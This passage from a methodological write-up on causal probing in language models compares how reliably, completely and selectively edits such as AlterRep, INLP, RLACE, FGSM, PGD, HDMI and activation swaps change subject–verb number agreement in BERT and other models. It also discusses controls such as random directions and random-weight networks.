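|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Writes in the other value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Writes in the other value, gradient-based | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Writes in the other value, gradient-based | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
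| PGD | Writes in the other value, gradient-based | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removes the property, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

RLACE finds the directions to delete by training an eraser against a linear classifier. The gradient-based edits use a nonlinear probe's gradients to change the vector so that the probe predicts the other value. FGSM does this in one step, PGD takes 40 small steps, and AutoAttack combines several methods. All three limit how much each of the vector's 768 numbers can change.

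Gradient-based edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Nonlinear edits may work better in earlier layers because BERT still has many nonlinear steps left in which to use information that a linear probe misses. Davies and Khakzar warn that more powerful edits can also do more collateral damage, and the low selectivity of the gradient-based edits in the final layer is consistent with this.

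The most relevant result comes from BERT's own frozen head, whose accuracy AlterRep lowered from 98.62% to nearly zero at most edit strengths. If the edit had only made the vector uninformative, BERT would have given the same verb form every time and still been right in many sentences. To be wrong almost every time, it had to choose the verb that matched the number AlterRep had written into the vector. This is much stronger evidence about the original head than a return to high accuracy after retraining.

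It is still unclear what AlterRep changed. By the final layer, BERT's representation nearly determines which verb it will predict, and in 98.62% of sentences that verb has the same number as the subject. The edit may therefore have changed a representation of the upcoming verb's number rather than the subject's. Sentences in which BERT originally predicted a verb with the wrong number could help distinguish these possibilities, and at that error rate the test set of about 305,000 sentences should contain roughly 4,000 of them. Edits at earlier layers would help too.

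Joshi and colleagues illustrate a further limit with a model that refuses harmful requests. If editing the model's activations changes how often it refuses, we can conclude that the edit affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that we have found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the edit would work on new kinds of prompts.

### Why removal scores so badly

INLP and AlterRep used the same classifiers in this experiment, but INLP's completeness was 0.33 and AlterRep's was 1.00. (The paper's discussion gives 0.35 for INLP, but both of its tables give 0.33.) Canby and colleagues suggest that the idea of removal is itself the problem. Changing the number of "boy" should produce something like the representation of "boys", which BERT and the probes have often encountered. A noun without number has no such counterpart, so nobody can say what its vector should look like or what a probe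 should output for it.

This objection also makes the low completeness scores hard to interpret. About 70% of the subjects in the data are singular, and the validation probes' training sample kept that proportion. If an eraser worked perfectly and the probe's output matched this base rate, the output would be about 0.2 away from an even split, and the eraser's completeness would be only about 0.6. Canby and colleagues reply that a validation probe should measure what BERT encodes, and that there is no reason to expect it to output the base rate because it never trains on edited vectors. But there is no particular reason to expect equal probabilities either, so some of the gap between removal and replacement may come from the measurement.

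Probes also limit the other scores. Selectivity here is measured on one other property, so an edit could destroy the verb's tense without lowering the score. A gradient-based edit might also change a validation probe's output without changing the information BERT's head uses, since the edit was designed to change the output of a similar probe. When Canby and colleagues replaced their nonlinear validation probes with linear ones, AlterRep's selectivity fell, though the ranking of the methods stayed the same at every layer.

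Whether the validation probe is trained before or after the edit also matters. If a representation holds duplicate copies of a property, a probe trained before the edit might make the edit look successful when only the copy it reads is gone. A probe trained after the edit, as in Jiang's experiments, would find the other copy and so show what information is left. It can't replace the earlier probe, though, which shows whether the information is still where it was.

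### An edit that cannot fail

In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) applied the same scores to newer models that predict the next word. On the agreement sentences, AlterRep's reliability was 0.77 for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct but only 0.49 for the much smaller Pythia-70M. FGSM and PGD both scored 0.61 on Pythia, so AlterRep's advantage in BERT's final layer does not hold for every model.

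Their own edit, HDMI, scored 0.87 and 0.89. It doesn't use a probe. To change "is" to "are", it takes the head's stored vectors for the two words and moves the representation in the direction

*u*<sub>are</sub> − *u*<sub>is</sub>

A step in this direction is the fastest way to raise the score of "are" relative to "is". This method is sensible for controlling a model's output but unsuitable for finding out whether the model uses a property, because a large enough step will always change the preference between the two words, whatever the model normally relies on. For example, we could use the same method to make a model prefer "lock" to "locks" and claim that we had changed the colour of the door, but the change in the verb wouldn't show that the model uses colour to choose it.

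HDMI's completeness of 0.94 on Llama means that a separate probe usually classified the subject as plural after the edit raised the plural verb's score. The head's direction for the verb and the probe's direction for the subject must therefore overlap. But we would also expect this if the final layer mainly encodes the number of the coming verb. An edit is evidence of use only if it is chosen without reference to the output it is supposed to explain.

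### Swapping parts of real representations

Instead of constructing a vector with a different value, an experimenter can borrow the value from another sentence. Take two sentences that differ only in the subject's number:

- the boy with the keys ___ the door
- the boys with the keys ___ the door

We run BERT on both, copy part of the second representation into the first, and let the original head finish. If *Q* is a projection onto the directions that we want to copy, the edited vector is

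*h*<sub>boy</sub> − *Qh*<sub>boy</sub> + *Qh*<sub>boys</sub>

If those directions carry the number that the head uses, the verb should change from "locks" to "lock". A second pair, in which only "keys" changes to "key", tests whether the head uses the number of the nearest noun. In the example with 768 coordinates, the two representations in this pair are identical, so swapping them cannot change the verb. The test correctly shows that the head does not use the nearest noun's number, although the erasure test, the gold labels and AlterRep would all have suggested that it does.

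Canby and colleagues describe RAVEL, a dataset and evaluation method that Huang and colleagues published in 2024, as a counterpart to their own work for edits of this kind. The main drawback of such methods is that they need training pairs of inputs that are identical except for one property. We can easily change "boy" to "boys", but it is much harder to change a word from a conjunction to a noun and keep everything else in the sentence the same. Matched pairs may not exist for part of speech, the property with the clearest result in the original experiments.

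We would also learn very little from copying the whole vector at the last layer, because this copies the answer along with everything else. Copying only some directions is more informative, but the result can be misleading. Suppose a representation has two coordinates. The first holds the subject's number, +1 or −1. The head's output depends only on the second, which is zero in every real sentence.

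| Vector | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Singular subject | 1 | 0 |
| Plural subject | −1 | 0 |
| Singular subject, after copying the diagonal direction from the plural one | 0 | −1 |

The diagonal direction gives both coordinates equal weight. Copying only that direction creates a value in the second coordinate that never occurs naturally, which makes the head output "lock". Copying both coordinates would not change the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) and Jiang both cite work by Makelov and colleagues on this kind of illusion, in which a swap changes the output through a normally dormant pathway. An experimenter can test for it by copying a larger set of directions that contains the original ones. If the effect disappears, it was probably an artifact of the smaller swap.

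The opposite problem arises when a model has several pathways that could each produce the answer alone. Changing one of them may have no effect because the others compensate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions. Here, that would mean changing the suspected pathways separately and together.

### Fairer random comparisons

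All these tests need a comparison with an arbitrary edit. Deleting the same number of random directions is often too small an edit for a fair comparison, because mean projection removes six to eleven times as much of BERT's vectors.

In addition to ordinary random directions, Jiang deleted better-matched ones, along which the data varied about as much as along the probe's direction (within 20%). Deleting these matched directions never removed more than 0.4% of a network's accuracy above chance. On a task that involved tracking the depth of nested brackets, deleting the probe's direction removed close to a third. The amount of variation removed can't explain that difference. A similar comparison for mean projection would show whether its effect on BERT depends on part of speech or just on the loss of high-variance directions.

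The number of deleted directions also matters. On the bracket task, Jiang deleted up to 100 of 128 directions, and the networks lost between 31% and 64% of their accuracy above chance even when those directions were random. When he deleted only 32, one network lost 83% of that accuracy if the probes had found the directions and 4% if they were random. The smaller edit gives much clearer evidence, even though it removes less of the property.

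He also tested two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after training them to track whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Deleting 256 directions reduced their accuracy above chance by 71% and 89%, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% for random directions. Probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs across this task and the bracket task, so the erasure was often incomplete. A complete erasure might have reduced the models' accuracy further.

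*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. This tests whether the whole procedure would report a finding where there is none, which random directions do not test. The paper's title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found apparent responses in its brain. Similarly, a probe trained on a BERT with random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, although that network had learned nothing about sentiment.

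The gold-label control alone would fail such a test, because restored accuracy hardly depends on the original head's weights. But a random head would predict almost no words correctly even before the property was removed, so removing it would not lower accuracy, and an experimenter would stop there.

A harder test would use a network that performs the task well without using the property, like those that Kumar and colleagues trained. Before drawing a conclusion about BERT, an experimenter could run the full procedure on such a network and on one known to need the property. The result for BERT would be informative only if the procedure distinguished those two networks.
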